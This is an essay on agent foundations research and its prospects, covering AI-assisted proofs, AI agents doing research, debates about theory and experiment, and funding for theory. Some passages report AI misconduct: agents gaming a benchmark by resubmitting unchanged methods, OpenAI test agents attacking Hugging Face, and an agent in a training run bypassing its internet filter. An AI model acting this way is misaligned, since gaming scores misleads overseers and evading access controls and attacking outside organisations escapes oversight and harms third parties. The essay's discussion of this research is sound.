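Three withdrawals out of 722 is a small number, but OpenAI found those problems in its own audit, and independent mathematicians will need much longer to read the rest. Mint also reports that some of them doubt whether the proofs are clear enough for others to understand and build on. But people do seem able to build on at least some AI-generated mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claims that a model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős, which the company announced in May, had already inspired further work.

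Even if many of the proofs fail, the release makes it hard to argue that AI systems can only look up known facts. It is weaker evidence about what AI systems can do in agent foundations, because the famous problems on the list were precisely stated and mathematicians had already agreed on what would count as a solution. A few problems in agent foundations are almost as precisely stated, such as Appel and Kosoy's question of whether a fast algorithm could match their regret bounds. Many others are much less precise, including the agent structure problem, which still lacks a definite conjecture.

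### When nobody has fixed the target

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens when an AI system must decide for itself what would count as an answer. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and time on powerful processors. One question was about language models' personas and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect changes in data that make a certain kind of model unreliable. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

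The agents did all the engineering themselves, except for one software bug that the researchers had to fix. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the graders gave their papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

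How the agents handled criticism is especially relevant to theory. One agent tried six hand-designed signals from inside a model, found that none helped, and concluded that looking inside the model offers no advantage. Its grader called this a huge leap. The agent's own AI reviewer had made the same objection, but among many other comments, most of them minor. The agents generally answered serious criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than changing the design.

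Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. But the sample was only two questions, both about experiments rather than theory, and the graders, who had answered the same questions in their own way, knew that an AI system had written the papers. The failures resemble what would go wrong with a vague target in agent foundations, where an AI system that gives up on the hard version of a question can always prove something about an easier one.

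### When somebody has

AI systems look far stronger when people have set the target beforehand. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five agents, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, try to reduce ten known failures in small language models, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. They scored progress on each failure with three to five benchmarks. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour, see the score and try again, for up to 48 hours.

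The best methods reduced every failure, improved results on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and worked on larger models. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea for a failure after 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct contest, since the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

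In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from one of the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The human ideas made no noticeable difference. This result doesn't contradict Nesov, because the experiment tested whether agents need advice about methods. People had already made the choice that Nesov cares about, by deciding that sycophancy was a problem and building the benchmarks for it. The agents in both groups had also read the same human research before they started.

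That reading visibly affected the agents' choice of methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that built on an earlier paper. On power seeking, 95% used one established family of techniques. In a sycophancy run without the literature review, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29.4%, although a single run is weak evidence. So existing research does steer AI researchers, as Nesov hopes and his critic fears. On two of the ten failures, the agents dropped their initial technique once another scored better. A score can therefore correct a bad start, but a theorist's agenda usually doesn't come with one.

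The quality of the target mattered too. Agents that worked against only one benchmark found methods that did not generalise, another case of Goodhart's law. A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance. Chen and colleagues see a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks and AI systems search for methods. They acknowledge that an agent has nothing to work towards if a failure is so new or rare that nobody has built a benchmark for it. Bowkis and colleagues similarly expect people to set the targets in the early stages of automation, but they worry that when AI systems later write their own metrics, a hidden flaw in one could spread to everything that other systems optimise against it.

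### A case from agent foundations

*Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory*, posted on LessWrong in mid-October 2026, is an example of agent foundations research done with substantial AI help. It is about what it means for an agent to trust its own future decisions.

For example, suppose a job takes two days. Finishing it is worth 5 to the agent, and each day of work subtracts 1. The agent would gain 3 by working both days, but it plans never to work. If it changes its decision for only one day, it loses 1, so no single-day change improves the plan, even though changing both days would. The post calls such a plan a time-slice Nash equilibrium. Never working is not an ordinary Nash equilibrium, which would let the agent change both days at once. An earlier post, *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, had already defined a version of Nash equilibrium for the successive selves of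 one agent.

The October post made extensive use of Claude Opus 5.5 to find and understand existing work and to draft some of the mathematics, and its author then reviewed and rewrote all of it. Much of that mathematics is standard, such as a proof that a plan is optimal after every possible history if changing a single decision would never improve it. The post ends with a tentative definition that is original as far as its author knows. It describes a set of possible histories in which an agent decides as a unit, and so might carry out a threat that hurts the agent itself. The author admits to being confused about what coherence means in games, and the definition doesn't yet specify which sets of histories make sense.

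This is one person's account, but it fits Wentworth's. The AI system helped with searching and proofs, and the person chose the concept. The account also suggests that the help has become more substantial, since an author who is unsure of a definition can now work out its consequences much faster.

### Cheap proofs

As AI systems get better at proving theorems, human skill at proving them and most half-finished proofs will lose value, but the same is not true of definitions.

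Suppose a researcher needs a month to write a promising definition and eleven months to work out its consequences. If an AI system can work out the consequences in a day, the researcher can try about twelve definitions a year instead of one. The researcher then spends nearly all of their time writing definitions, which is the part of the work that Lean can't check.

A strong prover would also give theorists some of the feedback they lack. Before trusting a definition of corrigibility, they could list policies it should exclude, such as bolting a plate over the shutdown button, and ask the AI system to prove that the definition allows one of them. They could also list properties that every corrigible agent should have and ask for proofs that the definition implies them, or counterexamples. These checks are the mathematical half of Wentworth's test for a true name, and they would become easy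 enough to run on every draft. In Carlsmith's terms, this would turn part of the conceptual work into work that people can check formally.

Somebody still has to write the list of cases, and a definition can pass all of them and fail on one that nobody imagined. A bad definition is also more dangerous when proofs are easy to produce. An AI system could derive hundreds of correct theorems from the definition that permits the steel plate, and a busy reviewer might mistake the number of theorems for progress.

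Stronger theorem-proving probably makes human work on definitions more valuable, but mainly when that work produces statements a prover can use. It helps much less with loose intuitions about agency, because an AI system would have to decide what they mean, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested handled such decisions badly. Theorists who want to benefit could start by turning their agendas into precise conjectures, each with a list of the cases it has to get right.

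The advantage lasts only until AI systems are good at proposing definitions too. That may happen soon, since Carlsmith already thought in 2025 that the best models were better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. Nesov's argument would then be much weaker, at least for people who trust those systems to choose their own problems. Kidd's argument would become more important, because someone would have to decide whether to rely on an AI system's definition of corrigibility.

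## The sceptical case: no feedback and perhaps no simple theory

Before relying on a definition of corrigibility, people need to know whether it fits real systems, and they can't learn that by proving theorems from the definition. Scientists usually settle such questions by experiment. But in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, Alex Altair (2025) writes that he can hardly think of how experiments would be relevant to his work. He spends his time reading mathematics books, pacing around, and trying to formulate and prove theorems.

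Sceptics have two separate objections to agent foundations research. One is that without experiments, nobody can tell a useful formalism from an elegant one that doesn't describe any real system. The other is that intelligence may be too messy for any compact theory, in which case better feedback would only help theorists realise sooner that they won't find one.

### Is there enough data already?

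Altair argues that powerful agents don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to build just for an experiment, and that existing AI models don't display the phenomenon he wants to understand. He also thinks he has enough data, because he has spent decades living among agents, and that he now needs to understand what he has already seen. Chemists, by contrast, needed much new information, because everyday observations fit many different theories of matter.

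Altair takes the theory of computation as his model. Transistors, gears or a clerk with a pencil can all carry out the same calculation. Once theorists had a good definition of computation, they could prove important results without looking at any particular machine. Altair hopes that agency is equally independent of what it runs on, though he says theorists are still working out which mathematical objects to use.

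The longest reply under Altair's post came from an anonymous commenter who doesn't work in AI safety. The commenter wrote that for every mathematical model that captures a complicated system, a million similar-looking ones fail, and only testing them on real systems shows which is which. Theorists can already study two kinds of real system, people and AI models that are easy to question. If a theory of agency doesn't apply to either, there seems little reason to trust it about the first dangerous AI systems, which may be just as messy.

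The commenter also thought that theorists do lack data, because they don't know which parts of a mind behave like an agent. The experiments on language models support this, since nobody could have worked out by reasoning alone that GPT-OSS-20B would go out of its way for useless keys, or that models would measure blocks less carefully when measuring was part of a larger task.

Altair replied that he hadn't meant "experiments" to cover all contact with reality. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions are realistic, and plans to look for concrete applications as soon as he has a theory that makes strong claims. After more than three years he didn't have one, and he wouldn't be surprised to need a few more years. In the meantime, outsiders can't easily tell an unfinished theory from one that is being shielded from tests.

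Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared the field to string theory, which concerns energies far beyond the reach of experiments. He complained that agent foundations makes no testable predictions about current or near-future systems, and that theorists use people and existing AI systems mainly as examples to fit their models to afterwards. Altair replied that he is trying to build a theory that makes such predictions, and that most of the field does not work by reasoning about idealised superintelligence. Showell said he would like to see those predictions.

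Altair's claim about existing models is harder to defend now than in August 2025, because AI agents have since hacked real organisations during tests. These agents may lack much of what he wants to understand, but they surely display some of it.

### What earlier theorists had to go on

The anonymous commenter claimed that attempts to do difficult science without close contact with evidence almost always fail. Another commenter, aysja, disagreed and listed ideas that people had reached largely by thinking: Einstein's account of simultaneity, Galileo's instantaneous velocity, information theory, Turing machines, and Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an "aperiodic crystal".

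They also disagreed about what such a list proves. The anonymous commenter pointed out that people remember the mathematics that became useful and forget the rest. According to aysja, the same is true of experiments, and a low success rate matters little if the successes are valuable enough. The commenter replied that a failed experiment at least eliminates a theory, while someone with the wrong mathematical model can go on proving theorems about it forever.

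Several of these thinkers had more evidence than the list suggests. When Einstein published special relativity in 1905, physicists had decades of measurements that fitted Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism. They had also repeatedly failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light. His thought experiments helped him work out what these results implied. In 1915, his general theory accounted for a drift of 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit, a discrepancy astronomers had known about for over fifty years. Schrödinger drew on experiments in which X-rays caused mutations.

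*Agent foundations* also gives the example of the physicists who got the first nuclear reactions and detonations mostly right on the first try. But before the first self-sustaining reactor in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team built a long series of smaller piles of uranium and graphite that could not sustain a reaction. They knew from theory to measure the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. A reaction dies out if this number is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The team could measure it safely in small piles and calculate how large a pile had to be to reach 1. Theory might ideally play this role in a gradual transition, but agent foundations has not yet given AI developers a number like that.

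The theory of computation is a better precedent for working without experiments. Altair wrote that Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers, though he said he was not very confident of this. Two commenters doubted it, and one recalled from a biography that Turing was working on a problem in pure mathematics. The problem, posed by David Hilbert, was to find a mechanical procedure for deciding whether any given statement follows from the rules of logic.

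The correction makes Turing's situation less like that of agent foundations, because he had a precisely stated problem on which to test his definition. He also had many familiar examples, since people had been calculating by fixed rules for centuries, and he modelled his machine on a person doing so with pencil and paper. Alonzo Church had independently proposed a definition that looked quite different, and the two turned out to cover exactly the same functions, which gave Turing a kind of confirmation that required no experiment.

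Definitions of goal-directedness disagree. A rock that blocks a pipe could pass a test based only on behaviour, but it fails Kenton and colleagues' test of whether it would adapt. Results about world models are more encouraging because Richens, Nayebi and others started from different assumptions and all concluded that sufficiently capable agents must hold certain information about their environments.

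Agency might also resemble a subject where theorists need measurements to know what to explain. Mateusz Bagiński raised this possibility in a comment on Altair's post, mentioning Kleiber's law, under which an animal's energy use grows roughly as the 3/4 power of its mass. An animal 10,000 times heavier than another therefore uses about 1,000 times as much energy. Someone who reasoned only from surface area, which affects how fast an animal loses heat, would expect the 2/3 power, and so only about 460 times as much energy. Geoffrey West and colleagues later derived the 3/4 power from the networks that carry resources around the body, but they already knew from measurements which exponent their theory had to produce.

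### Momentum or fitness

The other objection, that there may be no simple theory to find, would apply even if theorists could run experiments regularly. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the debate, credits the AI researcher Richard Ngo with introducing the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018. He used it for the view that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. The wiki adds that people also disagree about what the debate is about.

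Momentum is mass times velocity. If a 60 kg skater and an 80 kg skater stand on smooth ice and push off from each other, and the first moves away at 2 metres per second, the second must move at 1.5. We don't need to know anything else about them. Biological fitness is also a useful concept, but biologists can't calculate it from a few simple traits. A thick coat helps a fox in Norway but harms it in a desert, and a full account of fitness would have to describe the whole animal and its environment.

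Ngo thought human minds and neural networks both look messy, and doubted that a simple theory would describe them. He was especially sceptical of theories about the limit of ever greater intelligence. Nobody studies foxes by imagining a perfectly fit one, and he suspected that "perfect rationality" might make no more sense than a perfectly fit fox.

Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, answered that he also thinks rationality is closer to fitness, but that biologists still benefit from the theory of evolution. Daniel Filan mentioned the Price equation, which shows how a theory can be exact even when its inputs are messy. If offspring inherit a trait unchanged, its average value changes in one generation by

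Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where z is the trait, w is an individual's number of offspring and w̄ is the average of w. Suppose half of a population of beetles are green and have three offspring each, and the other half are brown and have one. If z is 1 for green and 0 for brown, the covariance is 0.5 and w̄ is 2, so the green share rises by 0.25, from 50% to 75%. The equation holds for any population, but somebody still has to count the offspring, and it does not explain why green beetles do better.

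Many theorems in agent foundations have this form. For example, Richens and colleagues derive how much an agent must know from how often it fails, but researchers still have to measure the failure rate.

Rohin Shah granted that imprecise theories can be useful but doubted that people could build much on them. Programmers write "x + y" without thinking about circuits because the addition almost never goes wrong, so they can stack many levels of software. If each of five levels worked nine times in ten, and the failures were independent, all five would work together 59% of the time. Shah thought a theory of rationality was at least two levels away from a real AI system, because it would first have to change machine learning, which would then have to change the system.

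Filan replied that engineers can build on unreliable parts if they know how unreliable the parts are, as they do with transistors. That would require theorems with tight error bounds, and Shah didn't expect any. The regret bounds proved so far mostly support him, since Kosoy's bound for agents with an advisor is far too loose for practical use.

Shah conceded that an approach based on gathering evidence would look worse if developers had to get everything right before a sudden jump in capabilities. The more gradual the transition, the less this concession helps the case for theory.

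Kosoy defended the idea of a simple theory by distinguishing a class of things from its members. Physicists can have a fairly simple theory of planets, but nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. A particular brain or network may likewise be complicated even if a simple theory covers intelligent systems in general. She also argued that engineers need theory most where testing is weakest. Car makers rely on chemistry and thermodynamics as well as tests, because a car might explode too rarely for them to afford enough tests to notice.

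By 2025, Ngo had largely changed his mind, writing in a comment on Altair's post that he now endorsed something very close to the view he had criticised. He had already taken up agent foundations by then, and in 2026 he gave what is probably the best argument for its ambitions. Before Darwin and Turing, he argued, people would have thought that life and mathematical reasoning were far too complicated for theories as simple as natural selection and Turing machines. We therefore can't tell from how messy a field looks whether it really is messy or just not yet understood.

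He acknowledges that some fields have never produced such theories. His examples in 2018 were what makes people happy and what makes start-ups succeed, and people still have no simple law for either. The anonymous commenter suspects that computation may have been unusually easy to formalise, in which case it's a poor guide to how easily agency can be formalised.

In fields with simple laws, researchers often found them by studying a whole class and leaving the particulars to measurement. The Price equation covers every population of beetles, but doesn't predict whether a given beetle will survive the winter. If agency works the same way, theorists might prove what any network must remember to do well in every maze. They would be much less likely to derive whether a particular network's goal is the charger or the corner, and developers would still have to test this by moving the charger.

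Existing AI systems don't settle the matter, because each side can fit them into its own view. According to *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence* (2025), realists, who think intelligence is one general thing, read scaling laws (the regular improvement of AI models with more data and computing power) as evidence of convergence on it, while pluralists see systems getting better at particular benchmarks. When a model fails, realists tend to blame engineering or a lack of data, and pluralists tend to blame a fundamental mismatch.

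### Progress without a theory

Some people who work on current models see no need to wait for an answer. Ngo reports that one of Anthropic's most senior alignment researchers told him the best way to judge whether the company was making progress on alignment was to use Claude and see how aligned it is. This is a critic's account of a private conversation, so the researcher may have meant something more careful. Taken literally, the advice would have failed with GPT-4o in April 2025, when the people who tried the sycophantic update before its release seemed to like it.

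In a discussion of Ngo's recent essays, one reader argued that events had vindicated the approach of Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Paul Christiano. Both expected people to build advanced AI from known methods and worked on aligning systems of that kind. Ngo agreed that they had been broadly right about how AI would develop, but said this didn't show that their research strategy was right. The reader then listed the safety research that seemed most real, including the mathematics of prediction behind Shai and colleagues' work on belief states, and a theory of agents based on causal diagrams, which Ngo counts as agent foundations.

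Another reader pointed out that people built steam engines more than a century before they had a science of thermodynamics. A third objected that James Watt's separate condenser had depended on Joseph Black's research into heat, although historians dispute how much Watt owed him. Even if Watt did depend on Black's research, Black was mainly an experimenter, so the example supports developing theory and practice together, which a gradual transition allows.

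### What would count as feedback

Theorists could get feedback without becoming machine-learning engineers. The most convincing feedback would come from predicting a result in trained systems that sceptics did not already expect. General relativity predicted that starlight passing close to the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian figure, so astronomers could test the two theories against each other during the 1919 eclipse. If a theory gives a result a 90% chance and sceptics gave it 10%, seeing the result makes the odds in favour of the theory nine times as high, whereas it would change nothing if sceptics had also given it 90%.

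Cole Wyeth, a researcher who took part in the 2025 debate, offered a prediction of this type. He thinks of language models as approximating an ideal predictor that favours short programs, so he had expected them to be fairly good at predicting the output of randomly chosen computer programs without extra training. He reported under Altair's post that they apparently are. But someone who did not know the theory might also expect a model trained on a huge variety of text to pick up unfamiliar patterns, and Wyeth called the evidence very loose.

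Shai and colleagues' fractal is a better case. Their theory predicted a detailed shape, which someone who knew only that transformers predict the next symbol would have had little reason to look for. The network was small and the researchers had chosen its data, so the next step would be a similar prediction about a commercial model. Theorists could also predict how accurately the odds in a text game can be inferred from successive models' choices. They should record what sceptics expect before running the test.

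A definition also gets feedback when it changes a test's result and somebody can check which result was right. Kirchner's score from condensation theory reversed the usual ranking of two interpretability tools on a task with repeated words. Researchers could check the new ranking by using each tool's concepts to change the model's answers and seeing which set gives them more control. If the tool with the higher score regularly gave less control, they would have a reason to revise the definition.

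Theorists can also learn from trying to build something. According to the anonymous commenter, Wentworth once wrote that when theory moves faster than expected and practice moves slower, the theory may have lost touch with reality. The commenter says that Wentworth later tried and failed to turn his own theory into a practical product. The sceptics want theorists to collect and act on this kind of evidence, though one failure doesn't refute natural latents.

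Impossibility proofs can be useful without any experiment, provided they change what people do. Turing proved that the procedure Hilbert had asked for could not exist, and mathematicians stopped looking for it. In agent foundations, theorists who saw that no agent can learn safely about every possible trap by itself began to study agents that ask for help, but this changed only the work of theorists. Bellot and colleagues' limits on predicting agents from behaviour could have a wider effect if a company planned to approve a system based only on its past behaviour, found that the theorem applied, and dropped the plan.

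## Funding theory as a hedge and as an option

Theorists need salaries while they look for this kind of feedback, so funders have to decide without it whether research that will probably fail is still worth paying for. Supporters of theory give two reasons why it might be, and often don't distinguish between them.

A farmer who mostly grows wheat can hedge against drought by planting one field of sorghum, which can still be harvested if the wheat fails. The farmer can also keep an old well clear without drawing water from it. The well is an option, because it lets the farmer start pumping at once in a dry season instead of spending months digging. The sorghum is useful even if nobody sees the drought coming, but the well is worth the upkeep only if the farmer will notice the drought early and couldn't dig a new well in time.

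AI safety relies mainly on iteration. A funder can hedge against iteration failing by paying theorists to finish a theory that would still work in that case. Funders can also buy an option by supporting enough researchers, students and written-up results for the field to grow quickly if it turns out to be needed.

### A $25,000 grant

In 2024 Ryan Kidd, who helps run the research training programme MATS, gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, an organisation that brings academics from other fields into AI safety. He thought some of the research it supported had a low chance of succeeding, but might be critical if events went worse than he expected, for example if developers failed to build an AI system that could do alignment research for them, or if AI capabilities suddenly began to advance faster than alignment. He thought the research might also be critical if advanced AI took longer to arrive than he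 expected.

If progress is abrupt, empirical methods are more likely to fail, but theorists also have little time. If advanced AI is decades away, even theorists who start later will have plenty of time. The case for funding theory now is strongest between these extremes, when work that begins today can be finished in time but work that begins in ten years cannot.

For the field as a whole, Kidd preferred MATS's mix of research to PIBBSS's. About half of the technical research that MATS supported was basic (he included interpretability and evaluations as well as agent foundations) and half was applied. But he judged PIBBSS by what it added to other work, and AI companies and MATS already covered the more established research. He was also impressed by the experienced academics PIBBSS had recruited, including Adam Shai, whose team found belief states inside transformers.

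He worried most that PIBBSS might drift towards mainstream interpretability, and he urged it to "embrace the weird". He gave the minimum the project had asked for, so that other donors would have time to consider it, and kept the option of giving much more later, which he said he might do.

Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and led it until that June, agreed with much of this but explained why the organisation had changed. She had not been entirely happy with its research output in the first two years, and had seen many seemingly compelling theoretical ideas produce nothing tangible because the researchers had no feedback to guide them. She still wanted ambitious research that started from theory, as long as the researchers looked for ways to test it. She favoured giving 10–15% of PIBBSS fellowship places to empirical machine-learning projects, and said she would start to worry above 20%.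 Lucas Teixeira, the research director, replied that new conceptual ideas, free from pressure for short-term applications, were still the central focus.

Kidd and Ammann were weighing two things a hedge needs. It must have a reasonable chance of working, which is why Ammann wanted feedback. It must also fail for different reasons than the main bet, which is a reason to keep some distance from current models. If those models are a poor guide to later ones, a theory refined by testing on them may be a poor guide too. If testing doubled a theory's chance of success but made it useless in half the cases where empirical methods fail, its value as a hedge would not change.

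Ammann's view seems right for most projects, because untested theory has produced little so far. A funder could still reasonably support a few projects that can't be tested on current models, as long as the researchers can explain what would eventually count as success.

### Years that money can't buy back

Nate Soares of MIRI gives a different reason for funding research early. In his toy example, aligning advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that many people can work on at the same time. The other 100 split into four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. If advanced AI is 26 years away, researchers have just enough time. If it arrives in 24 years, they fail, even if they finish the other 900 person-years.

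Soares thinks theory is mostly work that has to be done in sequence. Hundreds of people can observe how current models behave without waiting for one another. Theorists, however, need the right concepts, and he believes a field often finds those only after a new generation has grown up with flawed ones. He expects at most a handful of years between the first rudimentary artificial general intelligence and the point at which alignment has to work. Extra money and attention in those years would bring in many more researchers but add very little time for sequential work.

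In his example, a funder who arrives in year 5 with ten times the money has 21 years left for a 25-year job. More theorists could still pursue more ideas, which would raise the chance that one is good. But if each idea needs decades of one person's thought, the first success won't come much sooner.

Soares gives no evidence for the figure of 25 years, and the argument depends on it. Einstein took about eight years, from 1907 to 1915, to get from his first thoughts about gravity to general relativity. If agent foundations needs one such effort, a funder can wait much longer before funding it than if it needs three in a row. Soares is too pessimistic about this kind of research to want everyone to do it, but he would like a larger network of people to try.

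AI-assisted research might shorten the sequence. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that adding more researchers can't speed up even automated research indefinitely, partly because some experimental steps must wait for the results of others.

This constraint may affect theorists less than experimenters, since theorists rarely have to wait for a training run. If an AI system could think as well as a good theorist and 50 times as fast, it would do 25 years of a theorist's thinking in six months. That would greatly weaken the case for starting now. But a system that capable might already be one of those people needed the theory for.

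### The case for waiting

Kidd's debate opponent wanted to put off slow research until people know they have time for it. Under the moratorium Kidd imagined, everybody would suddenly have much more time than they had planned for and could begin it then.

Waiting saves money, which makes the objection stronger than it first looks. Suppose theory has a 10% chance of being necessary. A funder who waits until the need is clear can promise $100 million for the same expected cost as spending $10 million now, because they would pay in only one case out of ten. Waiting is better if ten times as much money makes up for the late start. If Soares's argument is right, the extra money might not be enough.

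Waiting also works only if a warning arrives early enough and people believe it. A company could announce a long pause in advance, but alignment methods may fail suddenly, without notice. The objection is therefore much stronger against theory meant for a long pause than against theory meant for an abrupt jump.

Kidd's opponent also doubted that developers would use a theoretical method better suited to an abrupt jump, even if theorists produced one. He thought they would go ahead with methods that are much easier because they rely on gradual progress. He could imagine exceptions if somebody found convincing evidence that a jump was coming, or if a theoretical method was so good that companies preferred it anyway, but he considered both unlikely. A hedge is useful only if somebody uses it when the main bet fails, so funders should ask theorists who would adopt their results, and why.

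### A worked example

The disagreement is easier to see with numbers, though the ones here are invented. Suppose theory is needed with probability 0.1, meaning that empirical methods alone would fail. Theorists succeed in time with probability 0.20 if they begin now and 0.05 if they begin later. Beginning now adds

0.1 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.015,

or 1.5 percentage points, to the overall chance of a good outcome. Suppose the same money could instead support empirical work that helps only in the other 90% of cases. That work does better if it raises the chance of success in those cases by more than 0.015 / 0.9, which is about 0.017, or 1.7 points.

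Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change | Gain from beginning theory now (points) | Empirical work does better if it adds more than (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Theory needed with probability 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Theory needed with probability 0.30 | 4.5 | 6.4 |
| Early start succeeds with probability 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Early start succeeds with probability 0.40 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
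| Late start succeeds with probability 0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Late start succeeds with probability 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The gain from starting now depends on how much an early start improves the chance of success over a late one, not on how promising theory is overall. If better AI tools raised both chances of success by 30 points, theory would look far more promising, but starting now would still add the same 1.5 points. If the tools mostly helped people who started late, the gain would shrink. Someone can therefore be optimistic about theory and still want to wait, or doubt it and want to begin now because they think a late start is hopeless.

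The chance that developers use the theory matters just as much. If they would use it only one time in ten, as Kidd's opponent might expect, the gain falls to 0.15 points.

The example also assumes that theory is useless whenever empirical methods work, but thinking about learned optimisers gave experimenters the idea of testing for goal misgeneralisation. Theory can also guide AI systems that do research, which would be a further gain whether or not empirical methods work. If theory added half a point in the other 90% of cases, its total gain would be 1.95 points, and empirical work would have to add about 2.2 points in those cases to match it. We should likewise count any help that empirical work can give where theory is needed.

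### The next grant

A funder usually decides how to spend the next few million dollars, and the value of that money depends on how much others have already spent. Suppose empirical work receives $500 million a year, and doubling that would add 10 percentage points to its chance of success in the 90% of cases where it can work. If each doubling adds the same amount, another $5 million, a 1% increase, adds about 0.14 points in those cases, or 0.13 points overall.

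Now suppose the first $5 million grant for theory gives the full gain of 1.5 points, and each further grant of that size gives half as much as the one before. The first five grants then give 1.5, 0.75, 0.38, 0.19 and 0.09 points. The first four beat empirical work and the fifth doesn't, so the funder should spend $20 million on theory. If the gain from theory were only a tenth as large, only the first grant would beat empirical work, and by a small margin.

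This supports Kidd's preference for a mixed portfolio. Both kinds of research can be worth funding without either being better in general. In this example, theory gets only a small share because it produces less per grant, but it gets some funding because empirical work is already so well funded.

But researchers may be scarcer than money. Suppose each theory grant also takes people away from empirical projects, and losing them subtracts 0.3 points overall. A theory grant then has to add more than 0.43 points, and only the first two do. The loss is large if the theorists would otherwise be doing good interpretability research. It is close to zero for a mathematician or biologist who would otherwise stay in their own field, and PIBBSS recruits such people.

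### What funders do

Spending on AI safety is growing fast. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives these figures for five of the largest funders, many of them best guesses:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
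| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

The total rises from $525 million to about $1.7 billion, although the bulletin warns that some money may appear in more than one row. It gives no separate figure for theory. If spending on theory stayed the same in 2026, theory's share of the total would fall by more than two thirds.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest of these funders. Its technical team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* set out plans to spend about $40 million over five months and listed 21 research areas in five categories, beginning with attacks on machine-learning systems and sophisticated misbehaviour by language models. This fits Kidd's impression in 2024 that the main funders had moved towards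 applied research.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn, is smaller but more open to theory. It expected to distribute $34.92 million in its 2025 round (*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, 2025). *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an analysis of the 89 recommended organisations, put the share for AI at 86%, or about $30 million. Neither the total nor the share for AI separates theory from other work. Soares was one of the twelve people who recommended grants (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025).

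Counts of researchers give a better idea of theory's share. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of three people work full-time on Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, and lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving among the agenda's funders. It also estimates that one to ten people work on natural abstractions and another one to ten study how agents can modify themselves without losing their goals. The total is between 5 and 23 people, compared with more than 500 who adjust existing models by training them on their outputs. This total leaves out other kinds of theory, which the review lists separately, and the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry.

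If each theorist costs $200,000 a year, 23 of them cost $4.6 million, or less than 1% of what the five funders gave in 2025. The first theory grant in the invented example was about that size, and it was worth making even when the gain was a tenth of the original figure. Funders therefore don't need much optimism about theory to justify keeping the field going, but to justify making it several times larger, they would need either that optimism or good reason to think that a late start would be much worse.

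In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and its partners launched the Alignment Project, the biggest recent public effort to broaden the field, with over £15 million. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* later announced a total of £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and 60 grants chosen from more than 800 applications. The grants average at most £450,000. Projects range from the economics of incentives to a training method whose results should be easier to predict, and the institute also lists learning theory as a research area. Some of this work is theory about how networks learn, which researchers can test now and which fits Ammann's approach better than Kidd's preference for weird research.

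The announcement said applications for another round would open in the summer. The fund's home page, *The Alignment Project*, now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. If Soares is right, a funding gap matters more for theory than for most experiments. An experimental team can often resume after a year without money, but a theorist who leaves takes half-formed ideas with them, and a successor may need years to rebuild those ideas.

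Small donors can fill some gaps. Manifund, the platform Kidd used, gave $6 million in 234 grants in 2025, an average of about $26,000 each, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Its regrantors, who distribute money on behalf of others, don't have to convince a committee, so they can support odd ideas more easily. But a grant of that size pays a researcher for a few months, and slow theoretical work takes years.

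### What the events of 2026 change

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI, 2026). On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to a Press Trust of India report (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

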